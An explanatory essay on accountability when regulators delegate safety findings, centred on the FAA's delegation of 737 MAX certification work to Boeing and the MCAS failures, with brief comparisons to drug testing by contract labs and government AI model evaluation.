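# Accountability when regulators delegate safety findings: aviation, drug testing and government AI evaluation

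## What a regulator hands over when it delegates a safety finding

Governments do not let companies sell airliners or medicines until someone has concluded that the product is safe enough. That conclusion is a safety finding when it is recorded and an official decision rests on it. Public agencies rarely have the staff to make every finding alone, so they delegate by relying on an outside party to make the finding or produce the evidence for it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, lets employees of manufacturers such as Boeing do part of its certification work. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges medicines on studies that drug companies pay for and hired laboratories often run. Public bodies that test advanced AI models, including the UK AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also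 use outside evaluators.

By the time a safety finding proves wrong, several people have contributed to it. One engineer ran the tests, another wrote the argument that the results met the rules, a reviewer accepted the argument and an official signed the finding. Each can say, often truthfully, that they did their part. This is called accountability diffusion, where nobody can make any one contributor answer for the whole finding.

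### The 737 MAX crashes

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A diver also died during the recovery work. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, a model the FAA had certified in March 2017 as an amended version of a design dating from 1967.

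A piece of flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), played a central part in both crashes. MCAS could move the horizontal stabilizer, the tail surface that pitches an airplane up or down, without any command from the pilots. Boeing first designed it for certain high-speed turns and later modified it to counter a tendency of the nose to pitch up at low speed. It relied on one of the two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS forced the nose down, then did so again when the pilots corrected. This happened more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

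Many people contributed to the Lion Air crash alone. A repair shop in Florida had rebuilt the faulty sensor, and a mechanic in Denpasar fitted it the day before the accident. The crew of the next flight had the same problem that flight 610 would have, and regained control by cutting power to the stabilizer. The captain left that out of the maintenance log, so the crew of flight 610 never learned of it. Boeing had designed a system that a single bad sensor could set off, and the FAA had approved it.

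Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. House Committee staff took this as proof that the regulatory system was broken, since a compliant airplane model had crashed twice in under five months. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel drawn from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, was more measured. It wrote in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that as systems grow more complex, rules are less likely to cover every scenario, and compliance with all of them "does not necessarily ensure safety." On that reading, everyone in the chain could have followed the rules and still produced a wrong finding, though the record on MCAS gives reason to doubt that everyone did follow them.

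### Four steps from test to certificate

The four steps in a safety finding are producing evidence, showing compliance, finding compliance and making the decision. American aircraft law separates these steps more clearly than most regimes do.

The applicant produces most of the evidence by drawing up the design, flying the tests and doing the calculations. ARSA's *Regulatory Compliance Training* (2024), a study sheet from a trade association of repair stations, reproduces the federal rule that an applicant for a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design, must submit the type design, test reports and computations. The FAA can order more tests, and under the U.S. Code's section on type certificates it must conduct, or require the applicant to conduct, any it considers necessary for safety.

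Showing compliance means arguing from that evidence that the product meets each requirement, and this too is the applicant's job. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compliance with applicable requirements*, a company seeking a type certificate must show that it meets every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it has shown this, and provide a statement certifying that it has complied. The regulator depends on these two steps but delegates nothing in them, because the law never assigned them to it.

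Finding compliance is the government's job. Someone acting for the FAA reviews the company's showing and decides whether the product meets the requirement. The FAA can delegate this work, which its own staff would otherwise do. The U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates* lets the FAA Administrator delegate to "a qualified private person" the examination, testing and inspection that a certificate requires. The main program for doing so is Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). A company with an ODA sets up an ODA unit, a group of its own employees who perform certification functions for the FAA. Members of such a unit were called authorized representatives during the MAX program, and the FAA now calls them unit members. One employee of a manufacturer may therefore show that a system complies, and another may find, on the government's behalf, that it does.

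Making the decision means issuing or refusing the certificate. Formally, the Administrator may delegate even this, and does so for individual aircraft, where members of the company's unit may issue the airworthiness certificate that each finished airplane needs. The FAA keeps the decision on new designs. According to *Organization Designation Authorization*, by the law firm Adams and Reese, the unit may review the design data, find compliance and draft the certificate's data sheet, but the FAA then reviews the package and issues the type certificate only if it agrees.

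The FAA keeps strong legal powers over whatever it delegates. Under the U.S. Code, it may rescind a delegation at any time, for any reason it considers appropriate. It may also reopen a delegate's action on its own initiative, and must change or reverse the action if it proves unreasonable or unwarranted. Since December 2020, the FAA has also had to check the underlying assumptions about human behavior before delegating findings on a design feature whose failure could be catastrophic, unless the task is routine. The FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) on its delegation policy requires the company, as ODA holder, to use "the same care, diligence, judgment, and responsibility" as the agency would.

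The FAA does give up close knowledge of the product. The official who issues a type certificate sees a package of findings, while the people who made the findings have seen the system. Suppose an engineer wrongly assumes that pilots will recognize a certain fault within a few seconds. The test team designs its tests around that assumption, the unit member confirms that the analysis follows an accepted method, and the FAA official confirms that every requirement has a finding beside it. The mistake gets through all three steps because nobody asks how fast real pilots react. The FAA has the power to reverse the finding, but the official has seen no reason to use it.

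### Why regulators delegate

None of this makes delegation a mistake. The FAA argues that it lacks the resources to keep up with an expanding industry, and that designees (its word for anyone, inside or outside an ODA, who acts on its behalf) free its own staff for safety-critical and novel work. Staffing figures support the first claim. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021), the FAA's certification service had about 1,350 employees and a budget of about $260 million in 2021 to oversee some 1,600 manufacturers, which is less than one employee per company. The Seattle office that mainly oversaw Boeing's airliners had about 40 employees.

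Regulators delegate to gain expertise and speed as well as to make up for limited staff. The people who understand a new flight-control system best are usually the ones who built it, and few of them would work for a government salary. The FAA says that amending a type certificate typically takes three to five years, and Congress has repeatedly told the agency to streamline the process, partly by delegating more. The FAA rejects the common charge that manufacturers certify themselves, saying that it has never allowed this and that it oversees delegation strictly.

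The long-run record favors delegation. Federal aviation authorities have relied on private individuals in certification since the 1920s, and in the decade or so before the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported in 2019, American airlines had lost one passenger in an accident. Delegation is therefore at least compatible with very safe flying. AVweb's *Review Panel* (2019) quotes the panel's conclusion that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" where the FAA's engagement and oversight are adequate.

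Overseeing delegated work also takes expert staff, and a 2015 government audit found that the FAA had no comprehensive way to determine how many people it needed to supervise its ODA holders. Direct involvement does not guarantee a correct finding either. FAA specialists took part in flight tests of the MAX's control system, including MCAS, before the agency certified it. The MAX is therefore weak evidence that a regulator doing all the work itself would have caught the fault, though it is more useful for showing what happens when someone later has to answer for the finding.

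### Accountability and the problem of many hands

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. This definition is narrower than the loose sense of good conduct in which the word is often used. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like a ruined career.

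Bovens requires all three. An agency that publishes its test reports is being transparent, but if no particular body has to read them and respond, Bovens would not call it accountable. The actor must also face possible consequences, because otherwise it is only supplying information. The forum need not punish anyone, but the actor has to know that it could.

The definition assumes that the forum can tell who the actor is, but often it cannot. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980): so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. He returned to it in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), with the Deepwater Horizon oil spill as one of his cases. In April 2010 a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico exploded, killing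 11 workers and releasing nearly 5 million barrels of oil. Several companies had worked on the well, and no single person caused the damage to the Gulf. But an investigator who asks instead who failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well may be able to name people. Narrowing the question in this way recovers some individual responsibility. Thompson concedes that it never recovers all of it, so everyone's combined share of the blame is still less than the harm.

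The term "many hands" covers two different situations. The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, where nobody involved is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. Delegated safety findings look more like fragmented responsibility. The engineer answers for the assumption, the unit member for the review, and the official for the signature, but the families of the dead have no single person who can answer for the whole finding.

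Bovens lists four ways a forum can assign responsibility for an organization's conduct. It can hold the organization accountable as a single actor. It can call the person at the top, who answers for everyone below. It can hold any member answerable for the whole, which is quick and usually unjust. Or it can judge each individual by their own contribution, which is the fairest method and takes the most investigating. Bovens had large public organizations in mind, and delegation makes each method harder because two or more organizations share responsibility for the finding. Boeing and the FAA have no common chief executive for a forum to summon, and a penalty on one does not address the other's share of responsibility. To judge individuals, an investigator needs records from both organizations.

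### Three ways to arrange the same work

Who hires whom determines how widely responsibility is split. In aviation, the company's own employees act for the regulator. In drug testing, the company seeking approval (the sponsor) hires a contract research organization (CRO) to run studies or analyze samples, and submits the data to the FDA. In AI testing, a government program can itself hire a contracted evaluator to design tests, run them or interpret the results. The table shows the basic form of each arrangement.

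| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who signs | Who can be sanctioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company employees act for the regulator (ODA) | The FAA appoints the company; the company picks unit members under procedures the FAA approves | The company | A unit member signs the finding; the FAA issues the type certificate | The company, which can lose its authorization; the unit member, who can lose the role |
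| The company hires a laboratory (CRO) | The sponsor | The sponsor | The CRO reports results; the sponsor submits them; an FDA official approves the drug | The sponsor, which can lose its approval; the CRO, whose data the FDA can reject |
| The government hires an evaluator (AI testing) | The testing program | The testing program | The evaluator reports; a public servant accepts the finding, if the program has given someone that task | The evaluator, which can lose the contract; the public servant, who answers to superiors |

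Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the safety finding is made inside the company that wants a favorable one. Although the FAA, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, considers a designee "legally distinct from" the employer while performing a delegated function, the employer still pays the designee's salary.

A CRO has less authority than an ODA, since it only produces evidence and FDA staff judge what the evidence means. But a reviewer cannot tell from a table of blood concentrations whether the laboratory actually measured them. Relying on a CRO therefore exposes the regulator to bad data, while relying on an ODA exposes it to bad judgment, and safeguards against one may not protect against the other.

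When a government testing program hires the evaluator directly, the developer doesn't pay the evaluator, which is a real gain. But the program then both buys the evaluation and judges its quality. It has some reason to keep quiet about a poor evaluation, because it chose the evaluator. The test may also not lead to a decision. An airliner cannot carry passengers without a type certificate, and a sponsor cannot sell a new drug without approval, but a government test of an AI model may end in a report that nobody has to accept or reject. If the report is wrong, there may be no signing official, meaning no named public servant who accepted the finding on the government's behalf and can explain why.

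## How the FAA delegated 737 MAX certification work to Boeing

Boeing engineers approved parts of the 737 MAX on the government's behalf, under authority delegated in several steps. In section 44702(d) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, Congress gave the FAA Administrator the power to delegate. The FAA set the rules for using that power in Part 183 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under those rules, the FAA authorized Boeing, and Boeing chose the engineers.

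### From the statute to the representative

The FAA's power to delegate dates from the Federal Aviation Act of 1958. Congress moved it to its current place in the law in the 1990s without changing its substance, according to the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), the rule that created ODA. In the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, Part 183 covers individuals designated by the FAA in Subparts B and C and organizations in Subpart D.

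Under Subpart D of Part 183, the FAA Administrator may delegate any function he considers appropriate under the statute. The regulation doesn't limit how much work the FAA can delegate, so the agency itself decided how much of the MAX certification to leave to Boeing.

A company that wants an ODA must show that it has the facilities, staff and experience for the work, and the FAA must see a need for the delegation. The company does the work through an ODA unit, which must have at least two people. The FAA must first approve a procedures manual that lists the only functions the unit may perform and sets out how the company will appoint, train and audit the unit's members. The FAA then sends the company a Letter of Designation, which makes it the ODA holder.

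A representative's authority came from a manual that Boeing had drafted and the FAA had approved, not from a personal appointment by the agency. The FAA wrote in 2005 that unit members "are not considered appointed by the FAA."

In return, the holder must give unit members enough authority to do the work and protect them from conflicting duties and interference, which is hard when the holder is also their employer. While the authorization lasts, the holder must keep the data behind each design approval, along with the name and a sample signature of everyone who performs an authorized function. The FAA may inspect any of this at any time. If the FAA suspends or ends the authorization, the holder cannot appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board.

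In principle, an investigator can trace a delegated approval to the person who gave it, but the records that the holder of the delegated authority must keep do not include the FAA's reasons for delegating the task.

### What changed from the older system

In the 1940s the FAA's predecessor, the Civil Aeronautics Administration, began appointing private individuals to do certification work. They included designated engineering representatives (DERs), who examined designs and tests for the government. Some DERs were independent consultants and others worked for manufacturers, so a company like Boeing was used to paying people who represented the government. But the FAA chose each DER, and according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, each one dealt regularly with a contact at the agency who oversaw the work.

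Organizations had also held delegated authority since the 1950s, at first for small airplanes, engines and propellers. By 2005 the FAA was running several such programs. Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) replaced them, opened delegation to more kinds of organization and widened the range of work the FAA could delegate. The FAA finished implementing it in 2009.

The FAA called the new method a systems approach. Its staff would check whether a company had sound procedures and followed them, and would spend less time on individual employees. The agency argued that approvals by delegated organizations had been as good as its own, and that its staff would spend the time saved on tasks more critical to safety.

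Of the 36 parties that commented on the proposal, 14 opposed it, including United Airlines and two unions, the Professional Airways Systems Specialists and the National Air Traffic Controllers Association. One commenter predicted that systems oversight would be less specific and technical, and would eventually reduce safety. The FAA replied that it already managed delegated organizations this way successfully.

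Boeing and other manufacturers, by contrast, argued that if the FAA was going to oversee systems, it should not review individual unit members. The FAA partly accommodated them. It would keep checking an organization's selections until the organization had shown that it chose well. Experienced organizations would appoint members with minimal FAA involvement, and the agency expected that some might eventually do so without any review of the members' qualifications.

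By the time of the MAX, Boeing was appointing and managing about 1,500 representatives. Boeing managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's technical experts, partly so that those experts would have fewer inquiries to answer. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a representative with a question first had to try to settle it inside the unit. Boeing's guidelines allowed direct contact with the FAA only on technical points, to understand a documented method of showing compliance, and the representative then had to send the unit a summary of the conversation.

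This saved a small FAA office many phone calls, but it also removed much of the routine contact in which a DER could have mentioned that something looked odd. The loss of that contact mattered once some representatives had concerns about MCAS.

### One task from plan to approval

To assess the safety of a new flight-control function, engineers work out how it could fail, how serious each failure would be and how likely each one is.

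The task starts with a certification plan, in which Boeing proposes which requirements apply and how it will show that it meets them. Someone has to accept the plan on the government's behalf. At this stage the FAA decides whether to keep the task of making the finding for its own engineers, which makes it a retained item, or delegate it to the ODA unit. On the MAX, the FAA also delegated the acceptance of about 40 percent of the plans at the outset. This practice did not appear widespread to JATR, though it did not review every other ODA.

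Boeing's engineers then do the analysis and write it up. If the FAA has delegated the task, a representative reviews and approves the work, which completes the finding unless the FAA reopens it. If the FAA has retained the task, an FAA engineer decides.

Even when the FAA retained an item, a representative would normally sign a form recommending approval. JATR found that Boeing's manual omitted this step for flight-test reports that the FAA had retained. Boeing submitted the data without a representative's recommendation, which was inconsistent with other ODAs. JATR members recommended that the FAA require the signature. The gap matters for establishing responsibility later because no named representative had vouched for those reports when they reached the FAA.

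The FAA can delegate a retained item later in the project, and it can take back a delegated one at any time. In practice, delegating is much easier because it reduces an FAA engineer's workload, while taking an item back requires someone at the agency to learn of a reason and have the time to act on it. JATR's members wanted the FAA to have enough experienced engineers that a shortage would not constrain decisions to retain work.

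Subpart D bars unit members from issuing any approval until the FAA has made the findings it reserved for itself. An item the FAA retains can therefore stop a project until an FAA engineer is satisfied. Once the FAA has delegated an item, the project no longer stops automatically for it, and the FAA has to step in on its own initiative.

JATR found that the FAA had initially kept the findings in safety-critical areas for its own engineers, including those on system safety documents related to MCAS, and then delegated them to Boeing's unit.

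JATR believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would likely have led to design changes that improved safety. This is a judgment by experienced regulators about something that did not happen, and another of their findings complicates it. The certification documents lacked key details about MCAS, such as which signals it used and how far it could move the stabilizer. Boeing had not updated the certification plans, or some of the safety documents, when it extended the software to low speeds. An FAA engineer who had kept responsibility for reviewing the documents would have needed to ask Boeing for the missing details, but would have had a reason to ask and the power to refuse approval until Boeing answered.

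### How the delegated share grew

The Department of Transportation OIG (2020), the inspector general's office that audits the FAA, compiled a detailed timeline of the MAX certification. The House Committee took its counts of delegated tasks from that work:

| Date | Tasks in total | Delegated to Boeing | Kept by the FAA | Share delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 87 | 28 | 59 | 32% |
| November 2016 | 91 | 79 | 12 | 87% |

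By the second count, four months before the FAA certified the airplane, the list had grown by only four tasks. Unless some tasks had been dropped from the list, at least 47 of those the FAA first kept had moved to Boeing. JATR, which counted certification plans instead of tasks, also found that the FAA delegated more of them as the project went on.

The delegated share rose from 32 to 87 percent, but the final share was not unusual. The House Committee cites FAA data showing that in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. ODA was meant to leave well-understood, low-risk designs to companies, so a high share is not alarming in itself. A rising share can also mean that FAA engineers have seen enough of a design to trust the ODA unit with the rest.

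We cannot judge from the counts whether that trust was sound, because they treat all tasks alike. A finding about a cabin sign counts the same as a finding about software that can push the nose down. A regulator could delegate 95 percent of the tasks while keeping all the dangerous ones, or hand over the one task that mattered while delegating only 10 percent.

The FAA sorted the certification work by risk, as it was supposed to, but it underestimated the risk of MCAS. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020), an aviation news account of the inspector general's timeline, the FAA concentrated on the larger engines, the landing gear changes and the new fly-by-wire spoilers, which are wing panels that respond to electronic signals. Boeing had described MCAS as a change to the 737's existing speed trim system that would rarely switch on, so the FAA did not emphasize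 it, and its engineers did not review it in more detail with Boeing.

JATR found it unclear how items were selected for presentation to the FAA's Boeing office. Other countries' authorities publish guidelines for this, typically based on how critical or novel an item is and on past experience. By that standard, JATR considered MCAS novel because it differed in important ways from the version on Boeing's military tanker. Boeing's engineers had not seen it as new, partly because the tanker already used it. When a regulator delegates according to novelty, the way a company describes a feature strongly influences who will check it.

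Boeing had applied to amend an existing type certificate. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FAA may allow this when the changes are not extensive enough to need a substantially complete new investigation. Parts of the airplane that the changes did not affect needed no fresh assessment. JATR concluded that this approach dealt well with separate changes but poorly with their cumulative effects, including how systems interact with one another and with the crew. Nobody had assessed MCAS as one complete function, and Boeing's description of it was scattered over several documents. The FAA or Boeing could have completed a given task correctly and still missed a danger that arose only when the changes were combined.

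### Twenty-four engineers and about 1,500 representatives

JATR counted 45 people in the FAA's Boeing office in Seattle, including 24 engineers, six of them senior. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, or roughly 62 for each FAA engineer and 250 for each senior one. The House Committee reports that the inspector general counted 42 FAA employees, including 23 engineers, for about 1,500 Boeing representatives, or about 65 per engineer.

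ODA was designed for the FAA to oversee Boeing's system, so the ratio does not mean that each FAA engineer supervised 62 people. The 1,500 representatives worked across all of Boeing's airliner programs, and the ratio does not measure the number or difficulty of the findings each one made. FAA specialists from other offices also worked on the MAX. The FAA had no method for setting staffing levels, so there is no benchmark for the ratio.

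The ratio overstates how much staff time the FAA had for oversight, because the 24 engineers also had to make the findings on items the agency had retained. An office in that position can free up time for supervision by delegating more tasks, but it then has more work to supervise.

JATR found that the office had two technical staff for each Boeing airplane program, some of them new engineers with limited airworthiness experience. It concluded that too few FAA specialists took part in the MAX program and that staff shortages "may have contributed" to this.

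The House Committee cites a 2015 inspector general audit, which found that the problems the FAA identified at ODA holders were often minor, such as paperwork errors, and not ones that could lead to the loss of a critical system. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions representing aviation employees sent the agency a dissenting report on its plans to reorganize certification. They wrote that the Boeing office "does not allocate significant resources to oversight" and warned that audits months or years after a finding were unlikely to catch an unsafe design. The unions' view should be discounted somewhat because they have an interest in more government jobs, but they gave this warning 20 months before the first crash, so it was not based on hindsight.

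### The FAA's defense and the inspector general's finding

In May 2019 Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, defended the program before a House panel. "This is not self-certification; the FAA retains strict oversight authority," he said, as quoted in Fox Business' *FAA delegated portions of Boeing’s Max Jet review to company*. He said the FAA delegates authority only to mature companies with a proven record, and that government officials were directly involved in the MAX review. The FAA had conducted 297 test flights, some with MCAS. The agency had made the same point about self-certification when it created ODA in 2005, writing that the program introduced no "type of self-certification."

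This is right as a description of the law, since the FAA decided what to delegate, could take any of it back and issued the type certificate itself. But critics mostly objected to who did the checking, and by November 2016 the FAA had assigned 79 of 91 tasks to a unit made up of Boeing employees. A contractor surveyed FAA staff for the agency, and draft results from February 2020 showed that 54 percent of employees in its certification service thought the FAA did not delegate appropriately. They answered after both crashes, which must have influenced some of the replies.

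FAA officials could take part in test flights without understanding what they were testing, which weakens Elwell's point about direct involvement. In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident.

The same audit found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. The inspector general attributed the misunderstanding of MCAS to limits in that process. FAA guidance did not adequately cover adding new technology to existing aircraft models, and there were gaps in communication. The FAA had also not yet adopted a risk-based approach to overseeing ODA holders, more than 15 years after it promised that ODA would free its staff for the most safety-critical work. By then, Congress had begun to change the rules.

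This finding does not clear everyone involved, because people can follow a certification process and still leave out something the other side needed to know. But it does make it hard to blame anyone for the decision to delegate the MCAS documents. The FAA had the authority to delegate them, and Boeing's unit then had the authority to approve them, so the decision broke no rules. To hold someone accountable for it, an investigator would have to ask who at the FAA made the decision, what that person knew about MCAS at the time, and whether the decision was reasonable.

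## How warnings about MCAS failed to reach the FAA

The FAA engineer who recommended letting Boeing approve MCAS told the inspector general's staff that he did not know Boeing had made the software more powerful, according to *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, The Columbian's account of the June 2020 timeline of the certification. Some of his colleagues at the FAA did know about the change.

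Between 2012 and 2017, people at Boeing discovered or decided five things that might have changed how the FAA treated MCAS. Most of the evidence comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose staff collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. The staff wrote for the Democratic majority and criticized both Boeing and the FAA harshly, but they quote Boeing's own emails and minutes.

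| Date | What happened | Who knew | Did a rule require telling the FAA? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A Boeing test pilot took over 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator | Boeing engineers and test pilots; at least four authorized representatives | No | Boeing went on assuming that pilots would respond in four seconds |
| June 2013 | Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS externally as part of speed trim | Boeing staff, including one representative | Representatives had no specific duty to report concerns | The FAA gave MCAS little attention |
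| March 2016 | Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speed | Boeing program leaders; FAA test pilots | Boeing should have updated its certification plans, but regarded its hazard assessments as internal | The FAA's Boeing office and training evaluators learned of it after the Lion Air crash |
| June 2016 | A representative raised concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings | The representative and Boeing colleagues | No specific duty to report concerns | Boeing made minor adjustments |
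| August 2017 | Boeing found that a sensor alert did not work on most MAXs | Boeing staff, including one representative; the software supplier | The approved design required a working alert on every airplane | Boeing put off the repair until 2020 |

Authorized representatives knew about at least four of the five. The House Committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

### The simulator test and the choice of a name

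In the 2012 test, MCAS moved the stabilizer when it should not have, and the pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond. FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to such a fault within four seconds. The pilot judged the result "catastrophic," the term certification engineers use for failures that could destroy an airplane.

Boeing repeated the finding in at least six versions of an internal document on MCAS's requirements between 2015 and 2018. It told the House Committee that it had found no record of giving these versions to the FAA, and that it was not required to do so. The committee's staff accepted that no rule required disclosure but argued that one should.

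One slow pilot is weak evidence about pilots in general. The Senate Commerce Committee later heard from a whistleblower who had given three crews a similar stabilizer fault in a simulator for the previous 737 model, which had no MCAS. The crews took seven, nine and eleven seconds to identify the problem and between 49 and 62 seconds to correct it, though all three recovered the airplane. This test was informal and also too small to settle the question. But because Boeing's safety case depended on the four-second figure, the 2012 result was reason enough to test more pilots.

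Seven months after that test, Boeing staff discussed what to call the system. According to the minutes, they saw a risk of "a greater certification and training impact" if they emphasized that MCAS was a new function. They decided to keep the name MCAS inside the company and describe the system to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. An authorized representative agreed. Boeing had a financial reason to care about training, since it had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each MAX if the FAA required simulator sessions for pilots moving from the older model. Southwest had 200 on firm order by January 2017.

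Boeing disputed this account of the meeting. In a September 3, 2020, letter, its chief counsel for regulatory and legislative affairs wrote that the participants had agreed "on keeping MCAS nomenclature" and that their manager had approved. The committee's staff replied that the letter omitted the rest of the record, which covered what Boeing would say externally. The staff's argument is stronger, because Boeing's letter is accurate about the internal name but does not address the external description. The inspector general also cited the meeting as an example of how Boeing presented MCAS to regulators "in order to meet program goals."

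A panel appointed by Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao to review the certification also called MCAS an extension of speed trim in its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), so the description was not plainly false. The 2013 decision is still troubling because, according to the minutes, Boeing's staff chose that description to avoid the greater scrutiny they expected a different one to bring.

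### The redesign and the test flight

On March 30, 2016, the two leaders of the MAX program, Keith Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, approved a change that let MCAS move the stabilizer further at low speed. Boeing needed the change to meet the FAA's requirements for how an airplane behaves near a stall.

Teal, the chief project engineer, later told House staff that when he approved the change, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a company pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to it. He said he had relied on the program's engineers, none of whom he formally supervised. Three months before the approval, an authorized representative had asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Information about MCAS was therefore failing to reach people inside Boeing as well as the FAA.

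Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA's training evaluators to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew's operations manual, and they agreed. House staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. According to the inspector general, quoted in The Columbian, the FAA official who agreed to the removal believed that MCAS "was still as originally designed."

Boeing submitted no documents to the FAA detailing its redesign of MCAS, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). It revised its hazard assessment to record that a pilot who took longer than 10 seconds to react would be unable to regain control, but did not share that document. It also withheld an analysis that rated the failure of an angle-of-attack sensor as potentially catastrophic but acceptable because it was so unlikely. Boeing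 considered this analysis internal, and the FAA was not required to review it. After the redesign, Boeing did not reassess what would happen if one or more components failed.

On a test flight on June 13, 2016, a Boeing pilot had trouble trimming the airplane (setting the stabilizer to hold the nose where the pilot wants it) because MCAS kept countering the adjustments. Two days later, an authorized representative raised concerns about MCAS activating repeatedly and about the effects of false sensor readings. Colleagues, mainly test pilots, discounted these concerns. Boeing reviewed the matter, found "No real requirement violation" and made minor changes.

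Another engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could gradually end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. This happened to the pilots on both fatal flights. When the FAA reviewed the MAX for its return to service, it listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and repeated MCAS commands as the second. Boeing employees, including at least one acting for the FAA, had raised both issues more than two years before the Lion Air crash.

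These messages look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. A new airliner produces many engineering queries, most of which turn out to be harmless, and investigators searched for the ones about MCAS. Still, the engineers had just watched the system resist a trained test pilot.

### The alert that did not work

The angle-of-attack disagree alert warns pilots when the airplane's two sensors give different readings. Boeing intended it as a standard feature, but the software made it work only on airplanes with an optional display, so it did not work on more than 80 percent of MAXs. Boeing had tested the software in July 2015 without noticing the problem.

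Boeing found the fault in the alert in August 2017, five months after certification. A representative agreed that the repair could wait until 2020, when Boeing planned to introduce another version of the MAX. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. The manual it gave Lion Air in August 2018 described the alert as though it worked. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 MAXs without a working alert.

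Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, told the House Committee that safety regulations had not required the alert. But once Boeing had included it in the approved design, every MAX had to have a working one. Even with that rule in place, the information did not reach the FAA, which is a reason to doubt that a duty to report would have been enough by itself.

The fault was discovered too late to affect the type certificate. It may have mattered in the Lion Air accident, because a working alert on the previous flight could have pointed the crew and mechanics to the new sensor. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* records that the agency required software to make the alert work before the MAX could fly again.

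### How concerns stopped inside Boeing

The managers and advisers between Boeing's representatives and the FAA let the representatives take only questions about documented methods of showing compliance to the agency. In June 2016 a representative asked whether pilots could cope with MCAS. Colleagues at Boeing answered that it broke no requirement, which left the representative with no unresolved compliance question to take to the FAA. A representative's job was to find whether a design met the rules, so a danger that the rules did not cover could seem like someone else's responsibility. The House Committee called this a "too-narrow view of compliance requirements."

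In February 2016, another representative emailed Boeing colleagues to complain that some Boeing groups gave the FAA detailed test plans and others gave none. "[T]here is no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting," the representative wrote.

Nobody had told the representatives that they must speak up, which is enough to explain their silence. Fear may also have played a part, since many representatives reported undue pressure in a Boeing survey that year. The Special Committee, which supported delegation, asked the FAA to clarify how and when unit members and FAA specialists should discuss technical concerns directly.

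### How knowledge stayed in one FAA office

FAA test pilots in Seattle knew about the redesign because it changed the tests they took part in. The FAA's Boeing office did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash, and neither did the training evaluators who had let Boeing take MCAS out of the manual.

The test pilots themselves had incomplete information about MCAS. The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* reports that some of the final control-system tests in late 2016 used an older, weaker version of MCAS because Boeing was still updating the system.

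The way the FAA divides its work partly explains the failure. Its Aircraft Certification Service approves designs, while the training evaluators belong to the Flight Standards Service, which the Special Committee described as a separate organization with its own policies, leadership and culture. The committee recommended that the evaluators take part throughout a certification so they hear of design changes made after the first plan. House staff added that no central authority at the FAA had overseen the whole MAX certification. JATR, quoted by FlightGlobal, found that information about MCAS had gone to "disconnected groups within the process," which made its implications hard to recognize.

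All three offices were part of the FAA, so delegation does not explain this failure. A test pilot could have told the Boeing office or the training evaluators about the redesign with a call.

### Whether delegation was the cause

The timing of the MCAS decision suggests that delegation alone was not to blame. According to the Special Committee, the FAA delegated the approval only after several years of review. When the FAA engineer recommended delegation, he did not know about the March 2016 redesign, even though it had already happened and the FAA had kept the task until then.

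Reading Boeing's safety assessment more closely might not have helped him either. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*, on the inspector general's 2021 audit, reports that the assessment left out key assumptions about how pilots would react. JATR's belief that more FAA involvement would have made MCAS safer therefore depends on an engineer noticing the omission. The FAA gave up its last routine chance to notice it when it delegated the approval.

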